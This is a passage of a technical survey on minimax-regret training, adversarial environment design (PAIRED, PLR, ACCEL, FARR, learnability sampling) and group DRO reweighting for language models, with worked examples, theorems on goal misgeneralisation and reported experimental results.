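
min over π of max over q of E_q[regret(π, θ)]

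which is called minimax regret. The game is still zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy now has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The two ways of paying the adversary differ only by the term b(θ). If the best possible reward is the same on every task, both adversaries have the same preferences.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the low-reward adversary in their cheese mazes. About 80% of the mazes it stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of those the random generator produced. The policies trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received any reward.

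Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw a similar collapse with a simulated hopping robot in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their adversary could twist the robot's joints, and over 300 training iterations they raised the limit on its strength from a tenth of the robot's own to the same as the robot's. The adversary rewarded for lowering the robot's reward then made the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. An adversary rewarded for regret kept the task solvable, and the policy it trained coped better with new masses and friction.

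### What minimax regret guarantees

Dennis and colleagues connect these methods to older rules for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation corresponds to Laplace's rule of treating all cases as equally likely, the low-reward adversary to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and the regret adversary to Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule.

They also prove a theorem that favours Savage's rule when tasks have a clear notion of success. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and rewards within each class vary by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. If some policy succeeds on every task where success is possible, then every minimax regret policy does so too. The always-successful policy's reward falls short of the best possible by at most the variation within a class, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A policy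 that fails on a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimise the maximum regret.

In one of their examples, the reward is between 75 and 100 for success and between −1 and 0 for failure. There are two tasks, and the second is impossible. A policy that never tries gets 0 on both, while a policy that tries gets 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the policy that never tries, because its lowest reward is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret selects the policy that tries, because its worst-case regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that never tries.

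A second example has five tasks. A safe policy earns 75 on every task. Each of five risky policies earns 0 on one task, a different one for each policy, and 100 on the other four. Under any distribution over the tasks, the risky policies' expected rewards average 80, so at least one of them has a higher expected reward than the safe policy. Ordinary training would therefore not select the safe policy under any training distribution. Minimax regret selects it over any single risky policy, because its maximum regret is 25 and theirs is 100. But the theorem does not extend to randomised policies. An even mixture of the five risky policies has an expected regret of 20 on every task, lower than the safe policy's 25, even though it fails a fifth of the time.

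Minimizing the worst-case regret can also lower the worst-case reward. In the earlier example with two policies and two tasks, A has regrets of 0 and 0.6, and B has regrets of 0.6 and 0. Playing each half the time gives a regret of 0.3 on both tasks, the smallest possible worst-case regret. This mixture earns 0.7 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2. The max-min mixture, which plays A a third of the time, earns 0.6 on both. A designer who needs a minimum level of reward may therefore prefer the low-reward adversary, if the tasks are feasible.

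### Keeping low reward and excluding impossible tasks

Scoring the adversary by low reward works well when it can choose only among feasible tasks. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small simulated racing car to drive any track built from five kinds of segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn. Each kind of segment had its own policy, and the adversary chose the order of the segments to minimise reward. A car that finishes one segment facing a wall may be unable to complete the next, so each policy had to learn to leave the car well placed for whichever segment came next. The adversary could not alter the segments, and the designer could forbid unrealistic orders.

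The adversary does not need a separate network. When the car finishes a segment, the algorithm estimates the future reward for each possible next segment and usually picks the one with the lowest estimate, but sometimes picks at random to explore. The researchers prove that a version for finitely many states and actions converges to the optimal values. In simulation, they tested the car on sequences of up to 25 segments and a second robot on sequences of up to five rooms. The method beat four alternatives on both, including one that scored the adversary by regret. This does not show that low reward is the better score, because the regret method also used a different learning algorithm and did not exploit the division into segments. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute its poor result to those two differences.

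Another option is to let the adversary propose impossible tasks but penalize it for doing so. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) call this method FARR in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. The designer sets a reward threshold, and a task counts as feasible if some policy can get at least that much reward on it. On feasible tasks, the adversary still gets more reward when the policy gets less. On infeasible tasks, the adversary receives a large fixed penalty.

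In the smallest example, the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of them locked, and the policy decides whether to try to fetch it. A failed attempt lowers the policy's reward. An adversary scored by low reward chooses the locked cabinet, so the policy learns never to try. With a penalty of 500 for infeasible tasks, the adversary switches to an unlocked cabinet that is hard to reach, and the policy learns to try every time.

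Lava World, a grid with a small platform surrounded by lava, shows how FARR differs from regret. The policy searches for a hidden goal for up to 20 steps, losing 1 per step. Stepping into lava ends the attempt and subtracts 15 from the reward, even if the goal is there. Lanier and colleagues set FARR's threshold at −10, which makes every goal in lava infeasible. The low-reward adversary always placed the goal in lava, and the policy learned to jump in immediately to avoid the penalty for searching. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour, because most possible goal positions were in lava.

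The regret adversary chose mostly feasible goals, but still included some in lava. Regret is zero on an infeasible task only if every policy does equally badly there, and in Lava World a policy that searches the platform first does worse than one that jumps straight into the lava. FARR's policy had the best worst-case reward among feasible goals, ahead of the policy trained with regret. On three simulated robots, FARR again did well in the worst feasible case, although regret also did well at some thresholds.

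These comparisons measured worst-case reward on feasible tasks, which FARR optimises directly and regret does not. Unlike regret, FARR requires the designer to know what level of reward to expect in use. It also takes a lot of compute, since Lanier and colleagues trained a separate policy on every candidate task to check whether the task was feasible. Their adversary found new tasks by random search, which would be slow when tasks have many adjustable features.

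### PAIRED: a designer and two players

Regret has its own practical difficulty, because b(θ) is the reward of the best policy for the task, and nobody knows that policy in advance. Methods that generate tasks automatically for a learner go by the name unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and the method chooses their values. Their own algorithm, PAIRED, estimates b(θ) with a second player. The protagonist is the policy intended for use, the antagonist is another policy that attempts the same tasks, and the designer is the network that builds them. Each round of training has four steps:

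1. The designer builds a maze by placing the start, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the designer and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to decrease it.

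The designer gains nothing from an unsolvable maze, since the antagonist and protagonist both earn zero. If the reward is higher for reaching the goal quickly, the antagonist earns more in easier mazes, so the designer does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist improves, the designer has to find harder mazes, which produces a curriculum automatically.

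PAIRED has three learners, so two-player game theory does not automatically apply. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer and the antagonist coordinate so that their joint choice is a best response to the protagonist. The pair then acts as one player whose payoff is the negative of the protagonist's, and at equilibrium the protagonist minimises worst-case regret. Without coordination, a weaker result holds at any equilibrium. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist and make the estimated regret zero, so at equilibrium the estimated regret is at most zero. The designer could switch to any other task, so the estimated regret must be at most zero on every task. The protagonist therefore does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a strong guarantee only if the antagonist is good.

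The researchers tested the trained policies on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per method on each maze. PAIRED's policies solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. The low-reward adversary's policies solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and domain randomisation solved neither. The methods' success rates were much closer on simpler layouts. A policy that fails 60% of its attempts at a solvable maze still has substantial regret, so although PAIRED improved transfer to new mazes, these results do not show that training reached the equilibrium.

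### Prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Training a network to design tasks is difficult, and later methods often don't use one. Prioritised level replay (PLR), which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates random tasks, tries the current policy on them, and gives each a score meant to approximate regret. High-scoring tasks go into a buffer of limited size. PLR then draws training tasks from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used for a while, and updates their scores as the policy changes. The rule that decides which tasks stay in the buffer acts as the adversary.

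A variant called robust PLR updates the policy only on tasks drawn from the buffer and uses attempts at newly generated tasks only to score them. The adversary therefore keeps control of the policy's training distribution, but the method needs more attempts for the same number of updates.

PLR can replay only what the random generator has already produced. ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds small random edits. After training on a task from the buffer, it makes altered copies, for instance by adding or removing a wall or moving the start, and keeps the copies that score high. A rare, useful task can then lead to many similar ones, and a series of edits can produce a complicated maze that random generation would almost never make. Both methods depend on the quality of the scores.

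### Why estimates of regret are biased

Two scores are common. Let V(o_t) be the policy's own prediction, from what it observes at step t, of the reward still to come, and let T be the length of the attempt. The first score, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), uses the highest reward R_max obtained so far on the task in place of b(θ):

MaxMC = average over t of [ R_max − V(o_t) ]

The second, positive value loss (PVL), uses prediction errors. If δ_k is the error at step k, meaning the reward received plus the discounted next prediction minus the current prediction, then

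PVL = average over t of max{ Σ over k ≥ t of (γw)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 }

where γ is the discount factor and w, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later errors.

MaxMC can underestimate regret because R_max is only the highest reward achieved so far. If a maze is solvable but no attempt has succeeded, R_max is 0, the same as for an impossible maze. MaxMC can also overestimate regret when rewards depend on luck, as can PAIRED's estimate. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin toss, whatever the player does. The true regret is 0. But if each player makes four attempts, the antagonist's best reward is 1 with probability 15/16 while the protagonist averages 1/2, so PAIRED's estimate averages about 0.44. PVL measures errors in the policy's reward predictions, so a policy that always fails and correctly predicts failure has a score of zero, however large its regret.

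Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what MaxMC and PVL select in practice. They used a simulated robot that finds its way with distance sensors, and 2,500 of its maps spread evenly from those a PLR-trained policy never solved to those it always solved. They compared the scores with the policy's success rate p and with learnability, defined as

learnability = p(1 − p)

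MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it often ranked solved maps alongside useful ones. Much of the training therefore went to maps the policy had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the policy predicts its own rewards poorly because it sees so little of each map.

Learnability is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance that the policy produces a successful attempt it can learn from, and 1 − p as the room for improvement. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier shown that, in two simple settings, picking the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. The next table compares the possible scores for a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

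| Task | Success rate p | True regret | Low-reward score, 1 − p | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their method, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries the policy on 5,000 random tasks and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains on an equal mix of these and new random tasks for 50 updates before choosing a new set. In three sets of environments, each policy was tested on the solvable tasks it did worst on. Sampling for Learnability's policies did better on this test than those of PLR and domain randomisation, and better than ACCEL's in the two sets where the paper reports that comparison. In a fourth set, where several robots share a map, they did better than the regret-based methods on hand-designed maps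 and on 100 random ones. With the single robot, all methods had similar average success over the full range of tasks, so the gain was in the difficult cases.

Another comparison suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues removed all unsolvable maps and ran their procedure with the score 1 − p, which is nearly equal to true regret when every map is solvable. This score performed as well as learnability. When they left the unsolvable maps in, the same score favored maps with low reward, solvable or not, and performed badly.

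Learnability applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and estimating p takes many extra attempts, which is practical only in fast simulators. Learnability also has no minimax guarantee, because a solvable task that the policy always fails has a learnability of zero (second row of the table). This could matter when a policy has confidently learned the wrong goal, since it may fail nearly every task that would correct it.

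### Two theorems on goal misgeneralisation

The mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese follows such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "true goal" for the goal the designer rewards and "proxy goal" for the one the policy might learn instead. A task is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A task is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true reward. Only distinguishing tasks can train the policy away from the proxy goal.

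Their first theorem, described earlier, is that ordinary training can return a policy with the wrong goal if the share α of distinguishing tasks is at most the tolerance ε. They prove it by constructing a policy that behaves optimally for the proxy goal on every task, but in a way that loses more than C on distinguishing tasks and nothing on the others. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy loses at most α on average in training, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, where the share of distinguishing tasks is β, it loses more than βC on average.

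The second theorem concerns minimax regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible reward under every distribution over the tasks. The share α does not appear in this result. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can see which task it faces, so one policy can behave optimally on each of them. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
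2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε under any distribution, including the one in use.
3. Expected regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward, so that gap is at most ε.

A policy that ignored the cheese would have large regret on distinguishing mazes, and the adversary would choose those mazes until the policy changed. If the adversary is also imperfect, but within δ of its own best response, the gap is at most ε + δ. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best reward under every distribution must be within ε of minimax regret, so any other objective that offers this protection must also achieve small worst-case regret.

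The first step of the proof fails if the policy cannot tell tasks apart, because there may then be no single policy that is optimal on all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, with a weaker bound. A distribution's irreducible regret is the smallest regret that any policy can achieve on it. The bound grows by the difference between the irreducible regret of the adversary's equilibrium distribution and that of the distribution in use.

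The example with policies A and B shows how large this can be. The adversary can always force a regret of 0.3. If 90% of use is task 1, A's regret is only 0.06, which is 0.24 lower. With the same usage, the minimax regret mixture earns 0.68, which is 0.24 less than A's 0.92. Irreducible regret can also make learning stall, as a later section explains.

### Three grid worlds

The three worlds in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theorems consist of random 13 × 13 mazes:

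| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

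In the third environment, a policy trained where keys are scarce may learn to treat them as valuable in themselves and waste time collecting more than it can use when they are plentiful. The classification of these mazes is approximate because it depends on where the keys and chests are.

The researchers compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL. They ran each regret-based method with two ways of finding b(θ). One used the highest reward obtained so far on the maze, much as MaxMC does. The other calculated b(θ) exactly, using shortest paths in the cheese worlds and checking 21,600 possible orders of collection in the third environment. The exact calculation is feasible only because the mazes are small, but it let the researchers distinguish failures of the regret objective from errors in estimating b(θ).

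Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing mazes in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Regret-based training usually needed far fewer:

- In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer.
- ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.
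- ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation in the keys and chests world.

The last result shows how much these methods depend on a good estimate of regret. When chests are rare, the policy seldom opens many of them by chance, so the highest reward on record is well below what is possible. The estimate is then too low on the mazes where regret is large. The adversary picks other mazes instead, and ACCEL fills the buffer with edited versions of them. PLR suffered less from the error because it doesn't edit the mazes it picks.

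Further checks support the explanation that these policies had learned the wrong goal. The failing policies could still navigate. They did well on non-distinguishing mazes, and on distinguishing ones they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys. In the dish world, the results also depended on the policy's input, which encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the researchers encoded each position once, domain randomisation became somewhat robust even at small shares.

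The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train in the cheese worlds because they made extra attempts at mazes to score them. Longer training alone did not close the gap in the dish world. Domain randomisation still failed there after 1.5 billion steps at small shares where most regret-based methods succeeded after 200 million.

The trained policies fell short of the theorem's guarantee in other ways. Most methods failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare, because an adversary that samples mazes has to find a useful one before it can repeat it. Some policies that performed well on average still failed for a few cheese positions when the researchers moved the cheese around a fixed maze.

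The edits in the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the underlying generator produced no distinguishing mazes. The designer therefore doesn't have to know the proxy goal or recognise the mazes that expose it, but the adversary must have some way to produce those mazes.

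### Generating the right tasks and rewarding them correctly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their results assume that training can include distinguishing tasks and that the reward on those tasks favours the true goal. If a simulator cannot move the cheese, the adversary cannot expose a mouse that ignores it. The second assumption may be harder to meet, since distinguishing tasks are unusual and designers tend to write reward functions with ordinary cases in mind. If the reward is wrong on an unusual task, a policy that does what the designer wanted will have high regret there. The adversary will then select that task repeatedly, and training will teach the policy to abandon the right behaviour.

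They also argue that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary is better at finding or inventing rare tasks with high regret. Their results with stronger adversaries fit the claim about finding such tasks. But a more capable adversary would also be better at finding errors in the reward, and the experiments did not test this because none of the three worlds had such errors.

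Papers from 2026 still differ on which score to use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats exact regret as intractable in complex environments and chooses tasks by learnability. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates problems in designing machine learning algorithms, including environment design, for which it builds on Sampling for Learnability. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) instead tries to estimate regret more accurately.

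Similar ideas now appear in language model training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, traces automatic environment design back to PAIRED. It says that regret plays the same role in building environments as learnability does in generating tasks for reasoning models. It also covers systems in which models produce the environments or tasks. Agent World Model uses a series of language model steps to build environments around databases and correct faulty parts. In ZeroGUI, a vision-language model proposes tasks for the current computer screen, then estimates the reward from screenshots.

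Such generators can cover far more situations than a maze program, which helps with the first assumption. The second is harder to satisfy when a model estimates the rewards. If the judge wrongly rejects one policy's good answer but accepts another policy's answer to the same task, the error is counted as regret, and an adversary rewarded for regret will look for more tasks like it.

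## Reweighting tasks while a language model trains

An adversary for a language model can reweight training data instead of writing prompts. In group DRO it only sets the weights on a fixed list of groups, such as data sources or types of problem, so it cannot invent an impossible task. It can still put nearly all the weight on a bad group already in the data, and much of the work on these methods has gone into preventing that.

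### The reweighting loop

Each training step has three parts:

1. Measure the model's average loss L_g on each group g.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Update the model to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

The step size η controls how sharply the weights change. The table shows two rounds with η = 1, equal starting weights and invented losses.

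| Group | Loss, round 1 | Weight after round 1 | Loss, round 2 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Translation | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.47 |

In round 1, logic's weight of 1/3 is multiplied by e^0.5, which gives 0.55. The products for the three groups add up to 1.78, so logic's new weight is 0.55/1.78, or 0.31. The model then trains mainly on translation, whose loss falls to 0.6, while the loss on logic rises to 0.7. Logic is now the worst group, but translation keeps the largest weight because the weights depend on each group's total loss so far, which is 1.5 for translation, 1.2 for logic and 0.5 for the third group. This lag steadies training, but a group can be the worst for some time before it gets the most weight.

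Now suppose the translation loss can never fall below 0.9, because the answers in the data are wrong, and the other two losses stay at 0.2 and 0.5. After ten rounds, translation has 98% of the weight, but the model learns nothing useful from the translation data.

### Topics, regularisation and excess loss

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, found a similar problem in a training set of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from at each step, so lower is better. On reviews, a model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, while one trained normally on the mixture had 43. Their method automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics and let the adversary multiply a topic's share by up to a fixed factor. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5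 points.

When they let the adversary pick individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst sentences were garbled and unlike any real test data. When they kept the topics but used raw loss, the model concentrated almost entirely on newswire, which is harder to predict than reviews even for a good model. They therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty, obtained from a simple model of word pairs. The difference, called excess loss, is a form of regret.

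Oren and colleagues gave the topics with the highest average loss as much weight as their method allowed. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced this abrupt reweighting with the exponential update, which was more stable. They then found that reweighting often did little for large networks, because changing the weights has almost no effect once the training loss is close to zero in every group. In one task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the smallest group was blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training data. Ordinary training and group DRO both fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group in testing.

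Group DRO helped when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large parameters, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%. On a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty did not help, but with early stopping group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%. A language model that sees each example once is less likely to fit its training data perfectly than one that makes many passes over a small dataset.

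Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights that gave every group equal influence. On the sentence task, the model trained this way scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training. They prove that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed weighting of the data makes the robust model an optimal solution. Without convexity, such a weighting may not exist.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to find fixed weights for the domains in the training data. It first trains a small reference model on the default mixture of text. It then trains a second small model against an adversary that raises the weights of domains where this model's loss is well above the reference model's. It discards the second model, averages the adversary's weights over the whole run, and trains a much larger model on data mixed in those proportions.

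With small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion, the method improved average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks by 6.5 percentage points. It reached the baseline's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% as much compute as training the large model. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. Perplexity still improved in all 22 domains, including those whose share fell.

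These results show that the adversary found a better data mixture, but training on a fixed mixture gives the large model no worst-case guarantee. The mixture also depends on the small models. When they had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web text. If the reference model has learned a domain badly, the excess loss there is small even when a better model could reach a much lower loss.

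### When the training loss hides failure

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model produces several responses, and each response i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The "group" in the name is the set of responses to one prompt, not a group of tasks.

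Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that this loss is a poor guide for an adversary. Every advantage is zero when the responses to a prompt are all wrong or all right, so a task the model always fails can have the same loss as one it has mastered. Their method instead sets the weights from the average reward on each task.

Prompts with zero advantages also distort the task weights, because they contribute nothing to the update. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the prompts in the first and 20% in the second have zero advantages. The first task then supplies only a fifth of the prompts that contribute to the update. Ramesh and colleagues correct for this by building each batch so that each task's share of the contributing prompts matches its intended weight.

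Giving priority strictly to the task with the lowest reward quickly pushed that task's weight close to one, where it stayed until another task became the worst. The remedy combines each task's reward with its latest improvement, so that a weak task that is already improving gets less extra weight. The full method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over GRPO. It also beat DAPO, a variant that discards prompts with zero advantages, by 6 points.

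### Groups based on current difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, form groups from the model's own results, so they need no labels for topic or difficulty. Their algorithm, Prompt-GDRO, adds four steps to GRPO:

1. For each prompt, estimate how often at least one of eight responses is correct, using recent attempts.
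2. Sort the prompts into ten bins by this success rate. A prompt changes bins only if it crosses a boundary by some margin, which reduces random switching.
3. For each bin b, keep a moving average S(b) of the loss, giving 12% weight to the newest value. An adjustment for the bin's share of the batch lets rare bins compete with common ones.
4. Multiply the advantages of all responses in the bin by exp(0.65 × S(b)), or by 15 if that is smaller.

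The method sets the weights with a version of EXP3P, an algorithm for choosing among options when the learner sees results only for the options it tries. EXP3P normally reserves a small share of the probability for exploring every option. Here the weights change how strongly each prompt affects the update, not how often the prompt is sampled.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems that a model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

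| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and measure overall performance, not performance on the worst group. In a separate test on the MATH dataset, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

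Rollout-GDRO, in the last column, does not change the weights. It varies the number of responses per prompt from 2 to 12, with an average of 4, and assigns more responses to bins where they should make the update less noisy. Its gains are about as large as those from reweighting, so this improvement does not require an adversary that changes the weights.

Panaganti and colleagues show that for B fixed groups, exponential weights correspond to minimising a smooth version of the largest loss:

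(1/η) log Σ exp(ηL_b)

This quantity is at least the largest group loss and exceeds it by at most (log B)/η. With ten bins and η = 0.65, that limit is about 3.5, while the rewards for wrong and right answers differ by only 2. The formula therefore does not tie training closely to the worst bin.

Early in training, the weights favoured bins with higher success rates than the typical prompt, rather than simply following the worst bin. One possible reason is that the loss in step 3 comes from the GRPO objective, which is uninformative when every response fails. The method seems to have worked more like the learnability score from robot navigation, which favours tasks that the policy solves some of the time.

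### Following a worst group that keeps changing

If the worst group changes often, weights based on total past loss can lag behind. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, counted these changes using smoothed losses or rewards. Per 1,000 steps, the worst data source changed an average of 41 times in fine-tuning on example responses, 31 times in training on preferred and rejected responses, and 20 times in reinforcement learning. Counts in individual experiments ranged from 0 to 124. Some of these changes may be due to noise when sources have nearly equal losses.

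Their algorithm, DUCB-OGD, combines a discounted upper-confidence-bound sampler with ordinary gradient updates. Measuring every source at every step would be expensive, so the sampler uses only the losses that training has already computed. It gives each source k the score

recent average loss + c / √N_k

and chooses the source with the highest score. Here N_k counts how often the sampler has used the source, with older uses counting less, and c sets the amount of exploration. When the sampler neglects a source, N_k shrinks and the second term grows, until the sampler tries that source again. In the experiments, the researchers added randomness so that each batch could mix several sources.

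The theory measures online regret, the cumulative amount by which the model's worst-source loss exceeds that of the best minimax model:

Σ over t of [ max over k of L_k(θ_t) − max over k of L_k(θ*) ]

Here θ_t is the model at step t and θ* is the minimax model. Zang and colleagues prove that with K sources and T steps, the expected online regret grows no faster than K^(1/4)T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks in proportion to (K/T)^(1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. No algorithm with the same limited measurements can achieve a better rate in general. The upper bound assumes that each source's loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks.

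One reinforcement learning run shows the benefit of discounting. At first, the model earned more reward on visual pattern puzzles from the ARC benchmark than on Countdown, a number game, but later it earned less. DUCB-OGD moved its weight to ARC soon after this reversal. A sampler based on cumulative rewards kept favouring Countdown for much longer, as in the two-round example.

DUCB-OGD had the highest worst-source accuracy in five of the paper's six main comparisons. In the sixth, a method that first trains a specialist model for each source did better. The paper reports no repeats for most comparisons, but in three repeated runs with one Qwen model, DUCB-OGD beat uniform sampling by an average of 2.6 points on the worst source. A training step took 21.94 seconds with DUCB-OGD and 21.90 seconds with uniform sampling.

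### Choosing the groups and their scores

Sagawa and colleagues grouped examples by misleading cues. In their bird photographs, for instance, water birds usually appeared over water, so water birds over land were a separate group. With this method, the designer must know the cue in advance. Difficulty bins do not require this, but their contents change during training. A prompt moves to another bin when the model learns to solve it, so good results on a bin do not show that the model has become reliable on any particular subject.

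Small groups also give noisy estimates and are easy to overfit. The bird dataset had only 56 training photographs of water birds over land. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned, so that training gave more weight to small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

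Weighting groups by excess loss gives less weight to those that are hard because they are noisy, but it requires a good reference model. Capping the weights limits the damage from noisy groups without a reference model. Weights can also depend on whether a task is improving. The rule of Ramesh and colleagues raises the weights of tasks that have stopped improving, which helps neglected tasks but would also favour a task with wrong answer keys. Zang and colleagues tested a sampler that instead favours sources whose loss is falling. When fine-tuning on example responses, it had higher average accuracy than DUCB-OGD on all three models tested, but lower accuracy on the worst source.

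The table compares ordinary training with reweighting in several experiments. All figures are percentages, and the last five rows use DUCB-OGD.

| Experiment | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, reweighted | Average, ordinary | Average, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| Example responses, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
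| Example responses, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

For hair colour, the worst group gained 41 points while the average fell by 2. In the experiment on example responses with Qwen2.5-7B, the average fell by slightly more than the worst result rose. Both figures improved in two of the language model experiments, so uniform sampling was not the best choice there even for average accuracy.

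A fixed mixture can also work better than an adaptive one. In preference training with Llama3.2-3B, fixed weights based on an estimate of each source's difficulty gave 80.2% on the worst source, compared with 77.4% for DUCB-OGD, and the averages were nearly the same. The same method gave 75.0% with Qwen2.5-3B, which was worse than uniform sampling.

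## Letting the adversary choose the objective

The adversaries described so far choose tasks, disturbances or data weights, and take the reward function as given. They offer no protection if the reward is wrong, for example if it scores flattering answers above accurate ones. They also cannot help when people want different things and no single reward suits everyone. In another family of games, the adversary picks the reward function from a set the designer specifies, and the policy has to do well under every reward function in the set.

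### Apprenticeship learning

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire set up an early game of this kind in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Their learner watches a demonstrator but does not know the reward. It knows only that the reward is a weighted sum of k measurable features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Let μ_i(π) be the expected discounted total of feature i under policy π, and μ_i(E) the demonstrator's total. The learner solves

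max over π of min over w of Σ w_i [ μ_i(π) − μ_i(E) ]

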